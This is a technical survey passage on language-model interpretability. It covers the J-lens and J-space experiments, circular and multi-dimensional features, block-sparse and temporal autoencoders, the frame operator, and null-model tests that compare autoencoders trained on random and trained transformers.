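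2. Take the inner product of r with every J-lens vector, scaled to length 1, and add the vector with the largest positive value to the active set S.
3. For each vector in S, compute its inner product with r. This list of numbers, g, gives the change in the weights that reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Change the weights by a·g, where a = (r · D_S g) / ‖D_S g‖² and D_S is the matrix whose columns are the vectors in S. This value of a reduces the error as much as possible in that direction. Set any negative weight to zero.
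5. Recompute r as x minus the new weighted sum, and return to step 2 until S contains k vectors.

The simpler matching pursuit changes only the newest weight in each round. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the weights exactly, which is more accurate but slower.

In the pentagon, suppose a greedy method with k = 2 receives y = f1 + f2 = (1.309, 0.951). Directions f1 and f2 tie in the first round, with inner products of 1.309. If the method picks f1 and gives it that weight, the residual is (0, 0.951). The residual's inner products with f2 and f3 are 0.905 and 0.559, so the method adds f2. The inner product with f1 is now zero, so only the weight on f2 changes, to 0.905. The method has found the right pair, but with weights of 1.309 and 0.905 instead of 1 and 1. Further gradient steps on the same pair would bring the weights closer to the correct values. However, the method would return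 the same answer if the network had produced y from f1 and f3.

For J-lens vectors, the pursuit gives a less repetitive list than a ranking by inner product. "Spider" and "spiders" can both rank near the top, but once the pursuit selects the first and removes its contribution from the residual, adding the second explains little of what remains. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies both methods to the same directions, using the pursuit to rebuild a direction from a few tokens and the ranking to list its highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the decomposition is not unique and that greedy selection can pick a closely related but wrong vector. In an arithmetic problem with 21 as an intermediate result, the vectors they grouped under 21 included those for "twent", 26 and 29.

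### How many vectors are active

Gurnee and colleagues choose k by decomposing each activation with more and more J-lens vectors and comparing the fit with one that draws on an equally large set of random directions. Both fits keep improving, because a large random set always contains some direction that points roughly the right way. The occupancy is the number of vectors at which the next J-lens vector improves the fit less than the next random direction does. Its median is near zero in the first third of the layers and then levels off at about 25, with considerable variation between contexts.

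They then set the number of vectors to this median and measured how much variance the fit explains. At the five layers they report, J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random directions did. The J-space's raw share of the variance is larger than this margin by the amount the random directions explain, although the paper's methods section describes the margin simply as the J-space's share.

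Both numbers depend on how the random directions are distributed. Activations are concentrated in some parts of the space, so if the random directions are spread evenly, a J-lens vector will beat most of them merely by pointing toward those parts. Random directions concentrated in the same way as the activations would be a stricter control.

Many active vectors can also evidently stand for one idea, such as "animals", so 25 active vectors need not mean 25 concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of the words were among the top 25 J-lens tokens. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present at some layer, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read.

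### Where in the model the structure appears

Gurnee and colleagues place the useful part of the J-space between layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Within this range, scores peak on a few tokens, and the same token tends to rank highest across neighbouring positions. In later layers, the top tokens match the model's next output. The pattern of similarities among the J-lens vectors also changes at about these two boundaries.

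All of this evidence comes from the lens, so it would look much the same if the early layers held similar content in a form that the lens cannot read. Another experiment partly avoids this problem because it doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the two unmixed cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the proportions changed, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show whether earlier layers contain concepts that the model could report.

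### Comparison with autoencoder directions

Sparse autoencoders offer the closest thing to a check on whether J-lens vectors belong to the model's larger frame of features. Gurnee and colleagues took each latent's decoder direction and used the J-lens to compute its score for every token. They then measured the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values lie far from the rest. After they excluded latents that mainly promote the next token, the latents that passed their kurtosis threshold made up about 15 per cent of the full dictionary at the layer with the highest share.

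One latent with a kurtosis of 20.9 responds to numerical limits such as "strictly positive", and its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and "lím". Latents for the variable in a countdown loop and for section headers in academic papers have a kurtosis of 0.3, and their top tokens have no apparent connection to the text that activates the latents.

So most latents lie outside the J-space, and those outside are largely the grammatical and bookkeeping features that the claim predicts. This result is weaker than showing that J-lens vectors belong to the frame. The latent for limits corresponds to several J-lens vectors, for words in different spellings and languages, which suggests that the frame contains a direction for the concept and that each J-lens vector only approximates it.

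A measurement on the model's weights supports this view. Gurnee and colleagues fed directions into the next MLP layer and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. The ratio rises to about 10 for J-lens vectors in the middle layers, but stays near 1 for the output directions of individual neurons. Early in the middle layers, however, the latents with the sharpest J-lens scores are amplified even more than the J-lens vectors. They take this to mean that the lens only partly captures the underlying structure.

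The tenfold ratio should be discounted somewhat, because J-lens vectors are constructed in a way that already favours directions that later layers amplify, as the singular value formula shows. The next MLP is one of those layers.

### Splitting a concept into two parts

The causal tests mostly use swaps. To exchange concept s for concept t, put their J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The best-fitting weights of the activation h on these two vectors are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Exchanging the two numbers in c gives c′, and the new activation is

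h + V(c′ − c).

Swapping two vectors leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When the vectors for Soccer and Rugby were swapped, it answered "Rugby".

This result is close to what we would expect from how the vectors were constructed. The more important question is whether directions outside the J-space that carry the same concept would work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with concept vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with k = 16 to split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts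 to the same length and used each for swaps across fourteen categories, such as languages and animals.

They ran a similar test on two-step questions. For an unstated intermediate such as "China", they averaged activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split the resulting vector with k = 25.

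| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success means | Target among the top five outputs | Target's answer ranked first |
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% (median) | Roughly 10–15% |
| Swap with pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Swap with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Swap with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The first test scaled the two parts to equal length, so it compared them per unit of length. In a typical concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, an advantage that the scaling removes. A second experiment also tested the remainder at greater strength. Gurnee and colleagues added a concept to the activations on a user's message, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked what it was. The J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often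 as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

Clamping is meant to test whether the remainder acts through the J-space. While swapping the remainder, Gurnee and colleagues hold the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an ordinary run, so that later layers cannot write the concept back into the J-space. In the naming test, the remainder's effect vanishes, and they conclude that it had worked through the J-space. The result supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because they describe clamping at every layer, and in the last layers the J-lens vectors nearly coincide with the rows of the unembedding matrix. Holding the coordinate for "Rugby" fixed there would keep the score of "Rugby" low no matter how the concept had reached those layers.

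The two-step test avoids most of this difficulty because the clamp applies to tokens for the intermediate, such as "China", while the answer is usually a different word. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent is therefore better evidence that the remainder acts through the J-space. The evidence is also stronger because the test measures a conclusion drawn from the concept, whereas the J-lens was built to find directions that influence the mention of a word.

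### Reasoning, reuse and routine work

Swapping single J-lens vectors also changed the results of longer computations. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, such swaps put the matching answer first in 54 per cent of trials on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. The two swaps should work at the same depth if the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8".

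If the vectors are a common format, several later computations should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues applied identical swaps to prompts that ask different things about the same item, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for those numbers do not match the vectors for single number tokens.

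The claim also predicts that the swap will not affect some tasks. In eight passages in various languages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the name of the passage's language for another, such as Spanish for French. When the model was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, its answer almost always matched the new language. When it was asked to continue the Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there does not show that the model is using it.

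In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, and "python" appeared much higher in its J-lens readings. They also measured the model's activations along a direction that distinguishes real Python from other code, after removing the direction's J-space component. The instruction barely changed this measure. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capitalisation, instructions shifted the corresponding measure by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that had the property shifted it by three to six.

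Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The model then reported a planted concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent, whereas switching off random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. Switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

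### Removing the ten strongest vectors

The broadest test removes J-lens vectors without choosing them for a particular question. At every position, across a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues set the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They left out any vector whose token was among the ten most likely outputs in an ordinary run, to avoid blocking the answer directly. Light, medium and heavy versions of the test cover different ranges of layers. The ablation disturbed predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions, where the heavy version brought accuracy close to zero.

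They then ran fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5. Even under heavy ablation, the model performed at or near its normal level on five of them: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, picking the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammaticality. On seven others, it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. These were decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same mathematical word problems. The model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

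Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow processing and flexible use of inferred content. But their tasks also differ in the form of the answer. Of the fourteen, the five where performance held up require a choice, a label or a copied phrase, while the seven where it dropped require the model to generate an answer. Trivia fits their interpretation poorly, because many such questions need only one step of recall, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists simple factual recall among the things that do not involve the J-space. The form of the answer cannot explain everything, however, since continuing a Spanish passage is also free generation, and the language swap did not affect it.

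### Limits that come with the vocabulary

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single-token name. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the failed swaps. They tried to extend the vocabulary with a "template lens" of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they average the activations at the end of short passages that w would naturally complete, and compute

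t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is that average, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and λ is a small constant. This direction separates contexts that lead up to w from the others. On words of one to four tokens it worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens became much worse as words grew longer. But template vectors sometimes jump to the final answer in early layers and miss the intermediate step, a fault they share with the tuned lens.

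The size of the J-space therefore depends partly on the choice of vocabulary. Adding vectors for longer words and phrases can only enlarge it, so the figure of 10 per cent covers only single tokens, not everything the model could put into words.

A list of active tokens also leaves out how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing which belongs to which. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings and have not measured how often this happens. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, now offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, and outside groups have begun to test the claims on models other than Claude.

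Gurnee and colleagues show that the same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the question, but they have not identified the mechanism that brings a concept into it. They also have no way to predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. Calling a task "automatic" partly means that the model could still do it after the intervention, so the division between automatic and flexible tasks describes the results but cannot yet explain them.

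## The view that a feature can be a subspace or a curve

On a third view, many features occupy a plane or a slightly larger subspace, with different values of the feature at different points in it. An activation is still a sparse sum, but each item in the sum may need several directions. The first two views give each feature a single direction, which can only represent how much of something is present. That works for Arabic script but less well for the day of the week, because no order along a line puts every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

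Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, made this case for language models. They keep the claim that activations are sparse sums and dispute only that each term lies on a line. In their version of superposition, an activation is

V1 f1 + V2 f2 + … + Vm fm,

where each f_i is a short list of numbers and the columns of V_i span the subspace for feature i. Different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If every f_i is a single number, this is the earlier sum of directions.

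### What makes a feature irreducible

The definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude unrelated features that are merely grouped together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. Under the first, a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example. Under the second, the feature is a mixture: its values fall into two sets that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. Dog breeds that each have their own direction would be an example. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition.

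A circle passes both tests. If points are spread evenly around it, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so b cannot be zero for a large share of the points.

Activations never fit such conditions exactly, so two scores replace them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475. The mixture index is not low, partly because the weekdays bunch at seven points and a line can pass through two of them. The cluster's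 scores stand out only in comparison with those of other clusters.

Both scores are purely statistical, so a circle would pass just as easily if later layers didn't use it. The argument therefore needs interventions as well as these scores, to test whether later layers use the circle.

### Finding circles and moving around them

Engels and colleagues start their search from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They argue that if the model stores a feature on a circle, the autoencoder will use many latents with similar directions to represent it. They therefore group latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, rebuild activations from one group at a time, and look at the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups in layer 7 of GPT-2, they found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score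 that combines the two indices. The open model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The full shape is closer to a cone, because another direction sets the circle's radius.

To see whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. At the token for the starting day, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation to the day's position on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts.

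In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five components. A plane is therefore nearly sufficient for this task. The circle from the autoencoder also worked, although its plane had not been fitted to the calendar questions. With this plane at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 points higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task at that layer. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect.

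Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curves for ages, temperatures and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of one value to the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

It is much less clear how common such features are in language models. Bhalla and colleagues chose each concept in advance and wrote prompts that varied little else. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts in advance, and found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether this was because few exist, because they failed to recognise some, because most have more than two dimensions, or because the clustering was too weak.

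### How many directions cover a circle

Even a handful of curved features could cause trouble for a dictionary of single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of directions it needs. Suppose a feature takes values of length t in a subspace of dimension d, including every direction in some small region of it. If a dictionary may use at most k directions for this feature on any one input, with k below d, and must get within ε of every value, the number of directions N satisfies

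N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. For k = 1 the exponent is d − 1, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

A dictionary of N directions can approximate each point on a circle of radius 1 using one active direction, with a weight of either sign. Each direction spans a line through the center, and the error is the distance from the point to the nearest line, which is the sine of the point's angle from that line. If the lines are evenly spaced, no point is more than 90/N degrees from one, so the worst error is sin(90°/N). An error of at most 0.1 requires 16 directions, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 158. Sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative weights, so each direction covers one side of the circle, and the two counts rise to 32 and 315.

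For higher dimensions, comparing areas gives a minimum: the patches that the directions cover must add up to at least the whole sphere.

| Dimension of the feature | Directions for 10% error, one active | Directions for 1% error, one active | Directions for zero error, d active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 158 | 2 |
| 3 | At least 200 | At least 20,000 | 3 |
| 4 | At least 2,350 | At least 2.36 million | 4 |

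The last column shows how much the result depends on k. Once an autoencoder can use d directions together, a basis of the subspace is enough and the bound no longer applies. With non-negative weights, a circle needs three directions, two of them active at a time, so an autoencoder with 64 active latents could represent 32 circles at once. The bound alone therefore doesn't force an autoencoder to split a circle into many latents.

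The L1 penalty gives an autoencoder a reason to use more latents than the subspace has dimensions. To rebuild a point on the unit circle halfway between two perpendicular latents, it needs a weight of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at the point needs a weight of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any other direction in the subspace to a basis lowers the average loss, provided the penalty is not too large. The gain shrinks quickly as more latents are added. If latents are evenly spaced on the circle and each point uses its two nearest, the average total weight is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same pattern in autoencoders trained with 4, 8 and 24 latents. More latents lowered the loss slightly, and each latent responded to a shorter arc.

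This view could explain feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues saw with their base64 latents. If the underlying feature is a curve, a growing dictionary never reaches a final list of latents. The proof about the L1 penalty does not cover TopK autoencoders, but a synthetic experiment suggests that they also split features when k is too small. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the autoencoder's output in a feature's subspace. For features with 16 dimensions, halving k from 64 to 32 raised the count from 32 to 647. For features with 4 dimensions, the count stayed near 8.

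Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two useful ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can capture the curve, using the same few latents for every point, or tile it, with each latent covering a short stretch. In practice, they found a mixture that they call dilution, in which many redundant latents respond to overlapping parts of the curve. Someone looking at one latent then sees only a fragment of the curve, and strengthening that latent can push the activation off the curve.

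They also tried to reassemble the fragments by fitting an Ising model to records of which latents were active. In this model from physics, pairs of on-off units make each other more or less likely to be on. On synthetic data, the strong couplings, both positive and negative, recovered the original curves. A search for co-occurring latents would miss latents that tile a curve, because they rarely fire together. The method is less reliable when one latent belongs to several curves.

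### Blocks in place of single directions

The alternative is to give the autoencoder subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, divide the latents into G blocks of b latents each. On a given input, block g has a list of values z_g. Its length ‖z_g‖ indicates whether the feature is present, and the individual values indicate where in the subspace the activation lies. The method looks for codes that minimise

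½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0),

where D contains the directions. This charges for each active block but not for the number of latents used inside it, which removes the reason to split a circle. They derive this penalty from a model in which each subspace is active with a fixed probability and, when active, takes any value within a ball with equal probability.

Exact minimisation is too slow, so they propose three approximations. The first keeps the k longest blocks. The second also makes the directions within each block perpendicular to each other. The third shrinks every block's length by a fixed amount and removes blocks that reach zero. None uses a ReLU, because non-negative values would limit each block to a cone.

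The change also affects what an experimenter can identify. Rotating the directions inside a block, and its values to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. At best the data determine the subspace, and no direction within it can be called the real feature unless the distribution of the block's values singles one out.

On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the three versions recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder and a best possible result of 99 per cent. The data matched the method's assumptions, so this mainly confirms that the method works when they hold. The results on DINOv3, an image model, are more informative because its activations were not constructed to match those assumptions. Blocks gave a shorter total description of these activations than single directions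 did, with the extra values that blocks require included in the total.

The experiments on vision models also show what the extra dimensions contain. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a well-known set of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. Fel and colleagues found one block in which the angle varies continuously, and each neuron appears to capture part of this variation. The same block contains components that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving within one block produced pretzels with different twists.

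Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks of 16 directions in DINOv3 rarely used more than about four dimensions, and that most concepts used two to four. They suggest this is unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. That reason does not apply to text, and they do not expect block sparsity to suit every kind of model. Block methods have since spread to robot control, where *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares them with ordinary autoencoders, the special case with block size b = 1.

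For language models, the closest test comes from Dalili and Mahdavi's own block method, SASA, which also penalises dimensions that a block doesn't need. On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 blocks of six directions, 20 of them active, with autoencoders with the same 24,576 directions and 120 active latents. For each of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, they picked one block, or up to six latents, that detected the family, and used the block's or latents' values to predict which member was present. Blocks reached 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for the best ordinary autoencoder. In Mistral 7B, adding a vector from the month block raised the total probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent, while control vectors raised it to at most 8.3 per cent.

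Blocks did worse on two other measures. They recovered 98.7 per cent of the loss, compared with 99.6 or 99.7 per cent for the ordinary autoencoders, and automatically written descriptions predicted their activity less accurately. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons in separate regions of its subspace. This looks more like several related features than a single irreducible one, so a learned block is no more certain than a learned latent to match a unit of the model.

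Choosing the width of the blocks is also a problem, since a circle needs two dimensions and other features may need one or ten. Splitting also persists in block methods. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) proposes blocks of different sizes and a new rule for choosing the active ones, and this rule reduces splitting.

### Structure that builds up along a text

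So far we have treated each activation separately, as sparse autoencoder training does. The training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that links one token's latents to the next token's. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming each token's active set is drawn independently from the same distribution.

In the two language models studied, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position grew steadily with distance from the start of the text. It stayed nearly constant in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics did not change over time. Up to about 80 per cent of the variance of a language model activation lay along the principal components of the activations at up to 100 preceding tokens.

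A limit on the number of active latents that is high enough for the tenth token may therefore be too low for the five-hundredth. Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations near a point vary in at least as many dimensions as there are active latents, an accurate autoencoder must activate different sets of latents for some neighbouring points. Small changes in the activations as a story progresses can then look like abrupt changes in features.

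Despite the assumption of independence, the loss allows a latent to stay on for a whole paragraph, and many latents presumably do, since neighbouring activations are similar. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty can also use more latents on later tokens, though a TopK autoencoder cannot.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first uses attention over earlier activations to predict part of the current one, and requires only the remainder to be a sparse sum. The predicted part divided stories into events and tracked the correct reading of garden-path sentences, which at first lead a reader to the wrong grammatical structure. Standard autoencoders did poorly on both. On this account, the new information at each token is sparse, but the accumulated context can be dense.

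### Circles made from separate features

A circle in the activations does not prove that the model has a circular feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced one from twelve separate features, one for each month. They marked which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress these lists and rebuild them. If f_i is 1 when word i is present and w_i is the word's direction, the network's output for word i, before the ReLU, is

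‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i.

The sum in the middle is interference, which was mostly noise in the original toy experiments but can help in real text. "December" often appears near "Christmas", so when their directions overlap positively, the presence of one word counts as evidence for the other. Months also appear more often with neighbouring months than with distant ones. They form a circle in the top two principal components of the word counts, and the network's month directions form one too. A linear decoder could still recover each month with an R² of 0.98, so the months remained separate features with overlapping directions.

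Whether the circle appears depends on how much the network must compress. A ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged twelve artificial features, whose correlations ran in a cycle, in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training, also favours overlapping arrangements because they need smaller weights.

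Prieto and colleagues also found circles that this does not explain. They trained networks on modular addition and on the relative positions of US cities, using data in which no pair of inputs was correlated. The networks still formed circles and maps, because the tasks required them to represent quantities such as sines, cosines and coordinates. In the city network, keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. Prieto and colleagues use "value-coding" for features like these and "presence-coding" for features that only record whether something is present.

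Their proposed test checks whether the arrangement follows co-occurrence. If features with similar directions tend to be active together, the circle may come from correlation alone, whereas a circle among uncorrelated features suggests a value that the model uses in its computation. This test is hard to apply to months in a language model, because neighbouring months co-occur in text and the model also needs their order to answer calendar questions.

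Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2, but the model answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, roughly what guessing would give. Correlation is enough to explain a circle that the model cannot use for arithmetic. In Mistral 7B, moving the activation within the plane changed the answers. They also tried positions that no real day occupies and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. But a model that compared the activation with seven weekday directions and picked the closest would divide the plane into similar sectors.

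Averaging the activations for two days would distinguish the accounts more clearly. On the circle, the average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday. Suppose we average the activations for Monday and Wednesday, including everything outside the plane, and ask the model what day comes two days later. A model that uses only the angle should answer Thursday, while a model that uses separate weekday features should give both Wednesday and Friday higher scores than Thursday. Mistral places phrases such as "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday, which is weak evidence for a continuous value, though weak activity in a separate Tuesday feature would have a similar effect.

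### Measuring geometry with the frame operator

On either account, a list of latents leaves out how their directions are arranged. Ivanov and colleagues recover some of this from the frame operator F = WWᵀ, whose smallest and largest eigenvalues are the frame constants from the first section. Reordering the features changes their table of inner products but not F.

They give the example of five features in three dimensions:

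rock = (0.5, 0.866, 0)
paper = (0.5, −0.866, 0)
scissors = (−1, 0, 0)
heads = (0, 0, 1)
tails = (0, 0, −1)

WWᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The eigenspace for 3/2 is the plane that contains rock, paper and scissors, and the eigenspace for 2 is the line that contains heads and tails. We can sort the features by the share of each one's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Here every share is 0 or 1, so the five features fall into two groups that do not interfere with each other.

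The same calculation gives the dimension of a feature that an autoencoder has split. Suppose N latents of unit length are evenly spaced around a circle, and all other latents are perpendicular to the circle's plane. Both eigenvalues for the plane are N/2. Each latent's share of a dimension, its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, is therefore 2/N. The N shares add up to 2, the dimension of the plane, however many latents the autoencoder splits the feature into.

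Ivanov and colleagues prove that the sorting is exact when the features' shares add up to the number of available dimensions. The total came close to this limit in 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, but they have not shown that language models reach it. Even when the sorting is exact, F can merge groups that have the same eigenvalue, such as two triangles in perpendicular planes. F is computed from the features' directions alone, without their labels, so it can't be used to determine whether Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or whether a circle arose from correlated words or from a value the model computes.

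## The view that sparse features come from the method

Most of the evidence so far, for both single directions and planes, comes from methods that must return a sparse answer, even when given random noise. A sceptic can therefore accept every decomposition described above and still doubt that the model uses those features in its computation.

The sceptic can also explain why so many latents have clear meanings. Text has sparse structure because most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Activations depend on the text, so a search for rarely active directions will find some that correlate with words and topics, even if no later layer uses them. A large dictionary makes such matches more likely, since a few of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

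Interpretability scores cannot settle the question because they only compare a latent with text. A language model reads passages that activate the latent, writes a description, and uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. This procedure does not test what the model under study does with the activation. Suppose a layer has a direction that records whether the text is in French, and no later layer uses it. A latent along that direction would get a perfect score, but deleting its contribution would not change the model's output.

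### Null models

A null model here is a copy of the experiment with one component replaced by random values. If the copy scores as well as the original, the score doesn't depend on that component. Deng and colleagues provided an early example when they compared real activations with Gaussian clouds. Later work has randomised parts of the experiment itself.

| What researchers randomise | What they leave intact | What an equal score would mean |
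|---|---|---|
| The input vector of each token, redrawn every time the token appears | The trained model and the autoencoder's training | The score does not depend on which words the text contains |
| The model's weights | The text, the architecture and the autoencoder's training | The score does not depend on anything the model learned |
| The autoencoder's encoder or decoder directions | The text, the trained model and the rest of the autoencoder | The score does not depend on learning those directions |

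Equal scores do not show that the things being compared are the same, because the metric may be unable to detect how they differ.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and redrew the rest. In a third, they used the weights saved before Pythia's training began. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams, mostly with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

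To score a latent, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of it, then used that description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activate the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When every occurrence of a token got a new random input vector, the scores fell close to chance, so the test can at least detect a complete lack of structure. The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

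The description score also failed to detect much poorer autoencoders. On the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These explained far less of the variance than the full-sized autoencoders, but their descriptions scored about as well.

Examples from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model help explain the high scores. One latent responds to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". The three strongest examples for "trainers" concern a tennis club, medical simulators and sports shoes, so the latent follows the token and not any one meaning. A random network can easily produce such latents, because it gives each token a consistent vector and random layers do not destroy sparse structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where D holds the feature directions and z the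 sparse weights, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the weights stay the same and are just as sparse.

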